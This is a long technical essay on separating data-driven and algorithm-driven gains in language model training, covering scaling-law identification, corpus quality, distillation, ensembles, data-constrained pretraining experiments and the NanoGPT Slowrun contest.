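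The larger difference is in how dataset size varied. Among the image classifiers, it barely changed until the later networks. Language datasets varied enormously, but they grew at the same time as the networks and the methods improved. Ho and colleagues list this correlation among their study's limitations because it makes the contributions of data, networks and methods hard to separate. The training text also changed, from a benchmark's own training set to general web text.

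### An old result in economics

In 1978 the economists Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved that larger samples alone cannot solve this problem. A history of an economy's output, inputs and prices is not enough to determine both the elasticity of substitution and the bias of technical change, meaning the extent to which progress favours one input. For any elasticity within broad limits, some path of biased progress reproduces the same history exactly. Determining either the elasticity or the bias therefore requires a further assumption about the other.

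The augmented scaling law shows how this happens. Prices in a competitive economy reveal the rate at which one input can replace another. The counterpart here is the exchange rate between tokens and parameters, the number of tokens that make up for removing one parameter. With α = β, it is

exchange rate = (A/B) × (b/a)^α × (D/N)^(1+α)

Suppose that, over some period, the number of tokens per parameter rises tenfold and the exchange rate rises 20-fold. An analyst who knows both facts perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns, α and the change in b/a:

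| Assumed α | Elasticity | Implied change in b/a | Progress favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 3.2 | data |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 1.0 | neither |
| 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.57 | parameters |

A modest change in the elasticity reverses the answer. The corrected Chinchilla coefficients imply an elasticity of about 0.74 and the preprint's fit implies about 0.95, which is a wider gap than the one in the table. Published papers don't report the exchange rate, so an analyst has to infer it from the same fit.

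Ho and colleagues get an answer by also assuming that a and b each grow at a constant rate. This helps only to the extent that the inputs did not also grow at constant rates. If tokens per parameter followed a steady exponential trend, we could not distinguish a steady bias in progress toward one channel from the effect of the inputs.

They checked one version of the constant-growth assumption by letting the pace of progress change once, at a cutoff year. With the cutoff at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterward than before. With the other cutoffs they tried, between 2016 and 2020, it was usually only slightly faster. They describe the test as underpowered, so constant growth is still assumed more for convenience than because the data support it.

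Another way to separate the two channels is to compare many producers at the same date. If several laboratories use the same methods with different amounts of N and D, one can estimate the exponents from their results without assuming anything about progress over time. Published language models provide some comparisons of this kind, but Whitfill objects that the laboratories did not use the same methods.

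### Data that would break the tie

Experimenters can produce the missing comparisons themselves. They would train an old recipe and a new one on identical text and vary the number of distinct tokens far beyond the usual range. The corrected Chinchilla law predicts how much the loss of a network with 1 billion parameters would fall, compared with the old recipe, if the new one doubled a or doubled b:

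| Distinct tokens | Tokens per parameter | Fall in loss if a = 2 | Fall in loss if b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 2 | 0.077 | 0.185 |
| 20 billion | 20 | 0.077 | 0.080 |
| 200 billion | 200 | 0.077 | 0.034 |

At 20 tokens per parameter, the two gains differ by only 0.003, which ordinary variation between runs could easily hide. Chinchilla's rule gives this ratio, so comparing two networks that follow the rule is about the least informative test possible. At 2 or 200 tokens per parameter, one gain is more than twice as large as the other.

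The longest of these runs needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one five-hundredth of what Chinchilla needed. A single network size would not be enough, because a or b will depend on scale if the new recipe changes an exponent, as the comparison of LSTMs and transformers suggests can happen. Repeating the grid at several sizes would reveal this dependence and show how far the result can safely be extrapolated.

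## Separating better data from better use of the same data

An experimenter can train two recipes on identical text. Published models rarely offer that comparison, because developers changed their text and their methods together. Three kinds of change can reduce the number of tokens a network needs:

- A better algorithm learns more from each token of the same text.
- A better corpus (collection of training text) has more useful tokens in it, because its makers removed garbled pages and duplicates or found better sources.
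- A stronger model writes some of the text, which is then called synthetic data. In distillation, a closely related technique, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot separate better algorithms from better data, because it includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. Their finding that progress in language models was almost entirely data-augmenting could therefore hold even if algorithms barely changed. Epoch AI's essay on software progress calls the finding consistent with a large role for data but weak evidence for it, because the fitted model sometimes attributed most of the gain to parameters after small changes to the fitting procedure.

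### A cleaner corpus in the scaling law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, give each corpus a quality score Q, between 0 and 1, and put it in the data penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ)

Matching this with B/(bD)^β gives b = Q^(γ/β), so a cleaner corpus has exactly the form of a data-augmenting gain.

To estimate γ, they trained a small network on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of web text, after replacing half of the tokens in some samples with random ones. Q, the share of samples left intact, ranged from 0.5 to 1. The fit to 63 runs gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401.

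Now suppose a developer trains this network on 1 billion tokens with half the samples damaged, and a year later trains it again, in the same way, on 1 billion clean tokens. The fitted law predicts:

| Run | Tokens | Intact samples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 billion | half | 3.96 |
| Second year | 1 billion | all | 3.83 |
| First year's text, but more of it | 2.02 billion | half | 3.83 |

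The algorithm did not change, but an analyst who knows only the dates, N, D and the losses would conclude that algorithms had doubled data efficiency in a year.

The apparent gain depends on the task. The same cleaning looks like a factor of about 1.8 when the test text is unlike the training data, and 1.6 in a parallel experiment on translation. In Subramanyam and colleagues' law, the exponent relating effective data to quality is γ/β, which is about 1 for the language model, so a sample with half its tokens scrambled was worth almost nothing. They instead take γ < 1 as a sign that effective data falls less than proportionally with quality.

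If the developer filters out the damaged samples instead of replacing them, 500 million clean tokens remain. By the fitted law, training on them gives about the same loss as training on the original billion, with half the compute. The analyst would again record b = 2, because the same loss now takes half as many tokens, but the total effective data, bD, is no larger than before. A filter that keeps a share s of the text increases effective data only if s × b is greater than 1. This condition matters only when a laboratory is short of text.

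Cleaning real web text has more complicated effects. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 corpora from a web crawl by filtering, removing duplicates and having a language model rewrite pages. They then trained more than 2,000 networks with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on these corpora. The changes to the text altered the exponents and prefactors of both the parameter penalty and the data penalty. The best ratio of tokens to parameters varied by orders of magnitude, and the ranking of the corpora depended on scale and on whether compute or data was the limit.

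So better text need not act as a single multiplier b, and some of its benefit may show up as parameter-augmenting. But some of the reported shifts in individual coefficients may be noise. Among the filtered corpora, each prefactor rose almost in step with its exponent, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.96, and a change in one can often offset a change in the other with little effect on the fit's predictions.

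### Text from a stronger model

Synthetic data makes compute savings harder to measure. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the training compute. Counted the usual way, that is a more than thirtyfold reduction in training compute.

But the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training the teacher takes 100 units and training the student takes 3, a laboratory that wants only one student uses 103 units and would have done better to keep the teacher. With a hundred students, the total compute per student falls to 4 units, which is a real saving. As the essay notes, distillation also doesn't by itself let a laboratory at the frontier reach a higher capability with the compute it has already used, so it mostly helps laboratories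 behind the frontier.

The same problem applies to data, because a student learns from text that reflects all of its teacher's training data. Counting only the student's own tokens makes it look more data-efficient than it is. This could affect the value that Qin and colleagues measured for paraphrased tokens, since the paraphrases may have contained knowledge that was not in the original text. Their paraphrasing model had 1.7 billion parameters, while the largest network they trained on its output had 600 million.

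Rewriting can also help without any outside knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often could not use a fact to answer questions after seeing it in the same words, even 100 times, but could when the training text expressed it in varied ways. Paraphrasing may therefore help partly by making better use of the same data and partly by adding knowledge from a stronger model.

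### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

In 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Epoch AI's essay credits him with the best case for this view. Forecasters tend to attribute any progress that compute doesn't explain to algorithms. Millidge would divide that remainder between algorithms and data.

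Part of Millidge's argument is that only a handful of recent algorithmic changes have had a large effect, chiefly reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on suitable data. Qwen3, a 2025 model, has almost the same design as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to the training text, which changed from mostly raw web pages to synthetic and specialist material aimed at the skills that developers measure. Spending on data also supports this view, as two data-labelling companies each had revenue of around a billion dollars a year.

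Epoch AI's essay estimates that progress of 10 times a year would compound to a factor of about a million between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. The two models do not look different enough in design to explain a gain that large.

Millidge acknowledges that the case rests more on experience than on detailed evidence. The comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 is also imprecise, because Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better. If developers choose text to resemble the tests, some of the measured gain will not carry over to other tasks. Millidge compares this to coaching a child for an exam.

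The main objection is that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* accounts for most of the estimated gain without any contribution from data. It explains all but a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain, and that factor has to cover better text, better tokenizers and everything else it did not measure. A commenter in the online discussion *we run out of data in 2028-2031* made this argument from an earlier version, in which the gap was only about threefold, but also pointed out a weakness in it, which is that both the total gain and the explained part are based on loss on ordinary text, while better data should help most on tasks such as answering questions. Fogelson, a coauthor of the paper, agreed that its framework concerns loss and said that it makes no claim about what drives capabilities more broadly.

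Given this reply, Millidge's argument still holds for capabilities, but it is weaker when applied to the yearly trends that Ho and colleagues fitted to perplexity.

Nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. The split is a guess, chosen to multiply to the known total.

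Comparisons that hold the recipe fixed are better evidence. *Physics of Language Models* cites Nvidia runs in which networks with 8 billion parameters each trained on 1 trillion tokens and differed only in which of three public corpora they used. Their average scores on ten tasks were 60.1, 57.0 and 53.2. This spread was larger than the gain from the new network component the study was testing. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an old and a new mixture of text at 300 billion tokens each, and the new one led to higher scores on every group of tests. Neither comparison yields a multiplier, because that requires knowing how many more tokens of the worse text would have reached the same score.

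### Has sample efficiency improved?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took the argument further in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026). He doubts that models' sample efficiency, or how well they learn from a given amount of data, has improved much over the last few years. He thinks laboratories have mostly broadened and improved what the models learn from.

Reinforcement learning, in this account, is a way of making data. A laboratory uses compute to have a model attempt a task many times, a checker picks out the successful attempts, and the model trains on those. Patel also points out that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can copy data, but not training tricks, by querying a public model, so their fast catch-up suggests that data matters more than the tricks.

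Patel then compares models with people. A person hears and reads perhaps 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, a gap of at least 50,000-fold. Larger networks need less data, but Patel calculates from the Chinchilla law that even an infinitely large one would need only about ten times less. The calculation is short. At the best split of compute, removing the parameter penalty altogether lets the data penalty grow by a factor of 1 + β/α at the same loss, so the data needed falls by

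(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is about 8.5 with the original coefficients and about 7 with the corrected ones. Raising a has the same effect as adding parameters, so if the law holds, no amount of parameter-augmenting progress could close the gap with people.

None of this measures how b has changed. The comparison with people shows that data efficiency is low, but it could still have risen quickly from an even lower level. Published research and staff who move between companies could also explain fast catching-up. Better recipes for scarce text do exist. The best one in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) was 5.17 times as data-efficient as the standard recipe at 200 million tokens. Patel's claim is therefore more plausible about what laboratories have done than about what algorithms can do.

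### Crossing yearly recipes with yearly corpora

Millidge proposed settling the question by training models with old and new recipes on old and new text. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also called for experiments of this kind. Patel and Han, whom *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites on the effect of newer corpora, published such an experiment in September 2026.

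Patel and Han chose a public training recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in network design, optimizer and training settings. The corpora run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger crawl. Patel and Han trained networks with different combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, they varied the size of the network, and with it the number of training tokens, to find the best split of compute for each combination. All runs used the same tokenizer and sequence length.

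Loss could not serve as the final score, because the corpora differed and a network best predicts text that resembles its training text. The final score came instead from OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The compute multiplier was a given budget for the 2019 version divided by the smallest budget at which the newer version matched the 2019 version's score.

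| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute multiplier | Yearly factor (one standard deviation either way) |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 12.0 | 1.51 (1.45 to 1.57) |
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 (1.19 to 1.29) |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) |

The 12.0 and 3.7 apply at 10¹⁹ operations. The 15 is the joint yearly factor compounded over six years.

Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent. They scored every combination of seven recipes and seven corpora at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, and a model that adds a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88 percent of the variance. The other 12 percent includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was run only once.

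If the gains in compute were independent, they would multiply to about 44-fold, but the joint gain is only about 15-fold. This can be true even if the effects add up in test scores, because such effects multiply in compute only if the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same rate for every combination of recipe and corpus. Given the joint gain, switching to the 2025 recipe after adopting the 2025 corpus cuts the compute needed by only about another 20 percent. Averaging over both orders of making the two changes, as Shapley values do, attributes about 72 percent of the logarithmic gain to data and 28 percent to recipes.

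The ranking of the corpora depends on the test. The Pile did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because it includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, which are of little use for general multiple-choice questions in English. The Pile's poor result also weakens an objection to the idea that data explains most large multipliers. The comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that Gopher matched two later model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute and without distillation or synthetic data. But both later families trained on the Pile, while Gopher trained on DeepMind's own corpus, so ordinary differences in text could explain much of the gap.

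The experiment is also very small, with a largest budget of about one 59,000th of Chinchilla's compute. Patel and Han think the balance could shift in either direction at larger scale. Small networks have little spare capacity, so they may gain more than large ones from careful filtering. But many recipe improvements keep large training runs stable and practical, a benefit that does not appear in small runs. Patel and Han tuned little besides the learning rate, so the uncertainty about the recipes is larger than the intervals suggest. They also left out synthetic data, text from human experts and better tokenizers.

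### Why neither multiplier is b

The corpus gain of 12.0 and the recipe gain of 3.7 are both compute multipliers, so they do not separate data-augmenting from compute-augmenting progress. As Groth warned about machines, the source of a gain does not show which input it multiplied. When text is plentiful and each run uses the best split, only the product ab affects the loss. The corpus gain could therefore be a = 1 and b = 12, a = 12 and b = 1, or anything between, and the same is true of the recipe gain.

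Text was plentiful in this experiment. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a network of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, and even OpenWebText has about 9 billion. We therefore cannot tell from the results which corpus or recipe would do best if the text ran out.

Most of the corpora are also selected from the same finite web crawl, so a stricter filter leaves less data to train on. If a filter keeps a tenth of the crawl and each remaining token is as useful as five unfiltered ones, the laboratory saves a great deal of compute but has half as much effective data. Training for many passes over the filtered corpus may then give worse results than training on a larger, lower-quality one.

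### Measuring a and b in the same grid

The design would separate the channels if it set N and D independently instead of looking for the best split at each budget. The experimenter could pair each of the 2019 and 2025 recipes with each of the 2019 and 2025 corpora. For each of the four combinations, networks of 50, 100, 200 and 400 million parameters would train on each of 125 million, 500 million, 2 billion and 8 billion distinct tokens, in a single pass. With three repeats, this would take 192 runs and about 5.7 × 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

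As with the doublings of a and b compared earlier, varying the tokens at a fixed network size tells the two gains apart. Suppose that the newer corpus has a compute multiplier of 12 in loss as well as in test scores. For the network of 200 million parameters, the corrected Chinchilla law predicts that the loss would fall by:

| Distinct tokens | a = 12, b = 1 | a = b = 3.46 | a = 1, b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
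| 125 million | 0.36 | 1.05 | 1.36 |
| 2 billion | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 8 billion | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Comparing the two recipes on the same corpus would give the recipe's a and b, and comparing the two corpora under the same recipe would give the corpus's a and b. If the recipe's b differed between the corpora, that would mean the recipe and the corpus interact. If the exponents also shifted, as Ardalani and colleagues found, the experimenter would have to report the multipliers at each scale instead of a single pair.

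All the networks would need to be scored on the same held-out text, preferably from several sources so that no corpus has an advantage. Qin and colleagues have already shown that much of this is practical. They varied fresh tokens from 30 million to 30 billion and network size from 14 million to 600 million parameters, and measured loss on held-out documents. They also tuned the learning rate and the weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, at two network sizes and adjusted them for the other sizes. Tuning matters even more here, because settings that suit 20 tokens per parameter may fail badly at 0.3, and the failure would look like a low b.

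The results should also state how much of the raw crawl each corpus kept, so that a laboratory short of text can calculate s × b. The experiment could include synthetic data by adding two corpora, both made by paraphrasing the 2019 text. One would be produced by a model trained only on that text, and the other by a much stronger model trained on far more. The difference in results between the two corpora would show how much of the gain came from the stronger model's knowledge.

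## Measuring data efficiency with the dataset held fixed

A simpler experiment measures data efficiency by itself. The experimenter fixes a collection of distinct tokens, gives each recipe as much compute as it can use, and compares the lowest loss each one reaches. Extra passes over the text count as compute, not as data. The data multiplier is how many times more distinct text the old recipe would need to match the new one. With unlimited compute, only the data floor is left, so any gap between the two recipes' losses comes from a difference in b.

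Researchers made measurements of this kind earlier in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from its own attempts at a task and data is counted in steps taken in an environment. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, compared how many steps successive algorithms needed to reach a given score. Efficiency doubled about every 10 to 18 months on Atari video games. On continuous control tasks, such as moving a simulated body, it doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact measurements of its situation and every 4 to 9 months when it saw only images. Counting steps leaves out compute, so an algorithm that trains for longer on each step also looks more efficient.

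### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest way to spend more compute on a fixed text is to repeat it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted an equation for the diminishing returns. It replaces D in the Chinchilla law with

effective data = D + D × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

where R is the number of repeats (one less than the number of epochs) and R* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Their R* was about 15. Four epochs then have the effect of 3.7 times as much text, which is why people say that about four epochs are nearly as good as fresh data. Sixteen epochs have the effect of 10.5 times as much text, and no number of epochs can exceed 16 times. A similar formula limits the benefit of adding parameters beyond what suits the text.

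In this equation, repeating the data again never increases the loss, but real networks eventually overfit and their loss on new text rises. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged this discrepancy and left out most of the runs that overfitted.

### Regularisation and ensembles on 200 million tokens

The main experiments in *Pre-training under infinite compute* used the same 200 million tokens of web text for every recipe. The standard recipe used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and the researchers tuned its learning rate, number of epochs and network size. Its best loss was 3.75, from a network with 600 million parameters trained for four epochs. A network with 1.4 billion parameters had a slightly higher loss.

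Much stronger regularisation (pressure against fitting chance patterns) fixed this. For the larger networks the best weight decay was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value. With weight decay, learning rate and epochs tuned together at each size, the loss fell steadily as networks grew:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The 3.43 is an estimate of this recipe's data floor at 200 million tokens. The exponent is about three times Chinchilla's, so a fairly small network already gets close to the floor.

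Ensembles, which average the predictions of separately trained networks, reached a lower loss. The networks in an ensemble were trained on the same text in different orders and started from different random values. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter networks got below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size. One explanation is that each network learns only some of the features that predict the text, and different networks learn different ones. Separate training seems to be essential, because ten networks trained jointly improved on a single network by only 0.02.

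To turn losses into multipliers, the researchers also tuned the standard recipe on 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. They fitted a curve through its four best losses and read off how much text it would need to match each new recipe:

| Recipe at 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | 1 |
| Tuned regularisation, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29 |
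| The same, with unlimited ensemble members | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the bottom one extrapolates first in the number of ensemble members and then in their size. The best models that the researchers trained had multipliers of 2.09 for a single network and 3.75 for an ensemble of five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. The estimated limit for a single network varied by at most 0.02 between random seeds, but the researchers advise treating all the limits as rough, so the 3.75-fold figure is safer to quote.

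Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, since every member has to process every token. Distillation removes most of that compute. The researchers had eight networks of 300 million parameters generate text, then trained one new network of the same size, the student, on a mixture of this text and the original. The student reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best regularised network of that size. It was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over that network. The eight networks had been trained only on the same 200 million tokens, so the text they generated added no outside knowledge.

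A single network could even teach a copy of itself. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.44 when the student trained on a mix of generated and original text. The original text was necessary, since a student trained on generated text alone had a loss of 4.07.

### Diffusion models on limited text

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random throughout a passage. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model gets new prediction tasks from the same text. In 2025, Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues separately reported that diffusion models outperformed autoregressive ones when training text was scarce.

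Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced this result and then repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both types. These are their losses on 100 million tokens:

| Recipe | 140M parameters | 257M | 664M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual weight decay | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
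| Autoregressive, strong weight decay | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Diffusion models lose their advantage over autoregressive models once both are trained with strong weight decay, so most of the original gap seems to come from poor regularisation of the autoregressive models. This doesn't show that diffusion is worse, because its reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, and the researchers reused the autoregressive models' weight decay instead of tuning it for diffusion. Diffusion also used far more compute. With the usual weight decay, the 257-million-parameter diffusion model reached its best loss after 483 epochs, while the autoregressive one took 8.

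Hiding tokens helps a little by itself. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive networks to predict the next token both from the original text and from a copy with up to half of the tokens hidden. Adding this to strong weight decay lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a network with 72 million parameters and by about 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion.

### A data multiplier worked by hand

How much text is that worth? Xu and colleagues fitted a curve to the strongly regularised recipe on 100 to 400 million tokens. For an infinitely large network, with D in billions, it is

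L = 0.30565 + 2.24905 × D^(−0.12476)

The recipe with hidden tokens has an estimated limit of 2.95596 on 200 million tokens. Setting L to that value gives

D^(−0.12476) = (2.95596 − 0.30565)/2.24905 = 1.1784

D = 1.1784^(−1/0.12476) = 0.268

The old recipe would need 268 million tokens, so the data multiplier is 268/200 = 1.34. The same method gives 1.06 at 100 million tokens, 1.28 at 300 million and 1.29 at 400 million.

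The multiplier depends on the curve fitted to the old recipe. With the same data and the same limit of 2.95596, the Chinchilla form gives 1.06, Muennighoff and colleagues' form gives 1.40, and another form gives 1.47. At 100 million tokens, the Chinchilla form gives about 0.7, which would mean that hiding tokens wasted data, even though it lowered the loss at every network size. A multiplier as small as 1.3 is therefore not very reliable, while one of 4 or 5 could still indicate a gain despite errors of this size.

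The Chinchilla form does badly here because it adds the two penalties. It implies that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount for every network. In these experiments the benefit of more text grew with network size, presumably because a small network can't absorb the extra text. Xu and colleagues propose a law they call SoftQ, which puts the sum inside a power:

L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

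When fitted to the smaller datasets, SoftQ predicted the results at 400 million tokens with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

The outer power doesn't change the elasticity of substitution, so Hao and Merrill's formula still applies to the sum inside. With the fitted values, the formula gives an elasticity of about 0.57, compared with 0.74 for the corrected Chinchilla law. By this estimate, adding parameters makes up for missing text less well than the Chinchilla law implies.

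### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) turned this kind of experiment into a public contest. Entrants train on 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. One track has almost no limit on compute, while others allow 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

In March 2026 Q Labs announced a tenfold gain in data efficiency. Its ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, matched the performance a standard baseline would need about 1 billion tokens to reach. Many of the improvements were changes to the network's design, such as running some middle layers several times.

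*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) raised the multiplier to 12.9 in June, with a loss of 2.987. The method gets many ensemble members from a few training runs, and its main version saves 128 copies of the network from two runs. The learning rate repeatedly rises and falls, and the method saves a copy at each low point. Each new copy also learns from the predictions of the previous one. A final step uses held-out text to set the weight of each copy's predictions.

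The multiplier varies with the test. For the version with the lowest loss, Mandal and colleagues report 13.2 on one set of science questions and 19.9 on another.

Slowrun's figures are not directly comparable with the 5.17 from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, whose standard recipe already repeats the text as often as is useful. Slowrun's baseline comes from Nanochat, a public training program, and Q Labs elsewhere describes that baseline as a one-epoch run. If the multiplier is based on the same kind of run, part of the tenfold gain comes from repetition, which can have a large effect. In Mandal and colleagues' experiments, going from one pass to four lowered a single network's loss from 3.802 to 3.365. Switching from that network to an ensemble of eight, each trained for 32 passes, lowered the loss only to 3.048.

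### Better algorithms or more compute?

The winning recipes nearly always used far more compute than the ones they beat. According to Q Labs, an hour on one machine provides about 100 times the compute used by the one-epoch baseline. The record listed on the day of the tenfold announcement took about 44 hours on two machines, roughly 8,800 times the baseline's compute.

A data multiplier of 10 could therefore mean either that better algorithms raised b or that someone substituted compute for data along a curve that was already available. Either way, the laboratory needs less text. But substitution requires extra compute for every new model, and the amount rises steeply as the options that need little compute run out.

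To tell progress from substitution, an experimenter can train the old and new recipes on the same tokens with equal compute, repeat this at several compute levels, and tune network size and epochs each time. If the new recipe reaches a lower loss at equal compute, that is progress. If the old recipe matches the new one's loss when given the same compute, the gain was substitution. If the old recipe's loss stops falling before it reaches the new one's, no amount of compute could have produced the gain with the old recipe, so b has risen.

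Tuned weight decay does well on this test. At 664 million parameters, Xu and colleagues' old recipe did best with 32 epochs, reaching a loss of 3.82. Their new, strongly regularised recipe reached 3.37 in 16 epochs, using the same text and half the compute. Some of that gain comes from the learning rate, which they tuned only for the new recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* tuned the learning rate for both recipes and still found that the old one overfitted as networks grew.

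Hidden tokens also look like a small amount of progress. They increase compute by requiring an extra pass through the network at every step. The old recipe would not have improved by using that compute for more epochs, because its number of epochs was already tuned.

Slowrun has records at several levels of compute on the same text, so it comes close to the full test:

| Recipe | Machine time | Loss |
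|---|---|---|
| Baseline, February 2026 | 47 minutes | 3.402 |
| Eight baseline networks, averaged | 6.7 hours | 3.264 |
| Best within one hour, April | 59 minutes | 3.195 |
| Best within two hours, May | 1.96 hours | 3.144 |
| Best without the time limit, April | 272 hours | 3.001 |

The one-hour record fell by 0.207 in two months with only a quarter more machine time, so nearly all of that was progress. By mid-March the one-hour recipe had already overtaken the eight averaged networks. Adding about 280 times more compute lowered the loss by a further 0.194. On this rough division, about half of the total fall came from better methods and half from more compute. (Machine time is an imperfect measure, because faster software also lets a run do more operations in an hour.)

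In Mandal and colleagues' figures, a fall of 0.1 in loss raises the data multiplier about 1.5-fold. Extending that relation to higher losses suggests that the one-hour recipe's multiplier rose from roughly 2 to roughly 5. This is a long extrapolation from three points, but it suggests that much of the tenfold gain did not need thousands of times the baseline's compute.

The *q0* results contain both kinds of gain. With 256 epochs in total, the new method reached a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for separately trained networks. Part of that gain came from learning from the previous copy, which adds up to about a third more compute by a simple count of operations. Without that step the loss was 3.028, still an improvement. The method also matched the old ensemble's loss with only 56 epochs, so it used much less compute on the same text. Increasing the epochs from 256 to 960 raised the multiplier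 only from about 12 to 12.9, a small gain for the extra compute, and almost all of it came from substituting compute for data.

Ensembles are harder to classify. *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes its methods as classical techniques from when text and images were scarce, and the best models on Penn Treebank used ensembles years ago. The whole step from 2.29 to 5.17 is a rise in b if the old recipe means a single network. If the old recipe may include an ensemble, much of the step is substitution along a curve that laboratories knew about but had no reason to use. Both descriptions are defensible, so researchers should state which one they use when they give an estimate. Allowing an ensemble on both sides is the stricter comparison and the better one for measuring a trend in algorithms.

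An ensemble can also be a bad use of compute. With enough compute for four passes over their text, Mandal and colleagues got a loss of 3.365 from one network that made all four passes and 3.687 from an ensemble of four networks that made one pass each. Ensembles become worthwhile once further passes over the text stop helping.

### From 200 million tokens to trillions

Leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times more than most of these experiments used. Q Labs says that how these techniques behave at larger scale is an open empirical question.

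*Pre-training under infinite compute* gives a reason for optimism that data-efficiency gains will hold at larger scales. It fitted a curve to each training recipe's best losses from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. The curves had similar exponents, between 0.23 and 0.24, and levelled off at similar losses, between 1.89 and 1.96. If two recipes had the same exponent and levelled off at the same loss, the data multiplier between them would be the same at every scale. Within the tested range, the multiplier stayed at about 5.

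Small differences in where the curves level off matter enormously at larger scale, however. Suppose both curves have an exponent of 0.24 and pass through the estimated losses at 200 million tokens, 3.75 for the standard recipe and 3.17 for the unlimited ensemble. The table gives the multiplier at 10 trillion tokens for different final losses within the fitted range:

| Final loss, old recipe | Final loss, new recipe | Data multiplier |
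|---|---|---|
| 1.96 | 1.96 | 5.1 |
| 1.96 | 1.89 | about 1,000 |
| 1.89 | 1.96 | 0.55 |

In theory, two recipes that both learn perfectly from unlimited data should end at the same loss, which favours the first row. The fits can't confirm this. Xu and colleagues' curve, fitted to similar web text, levels off at 0.31 instead of about 1.9, so these small datasets evidently provide little information about the loss with unlimited data.

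*Pre-training under infinite compute* reports encouraging results from a larger experiment, which continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing model with 3 billion parameters, on mathematical text. An ensemble of four copies, each trained for four epochs on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.4 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained with the usual settings on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 percent. The ensemble processed about 64 billion tokens in total, so it used slightly less training compute and far less text. The paper reports a data multiplier of 17.5.

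That figure probably overstates the new recipe's advantage. The usual settings included a large batch size (the amount of text processed between updates), and reducing it raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent without any repetition or ensemble. Nobody applied the same correction to the run on 73 billion tokens. Llama had also been trained on a huge amount of other text beforehand, so the experiment does not show how to train a model from scratch when text is scarce.

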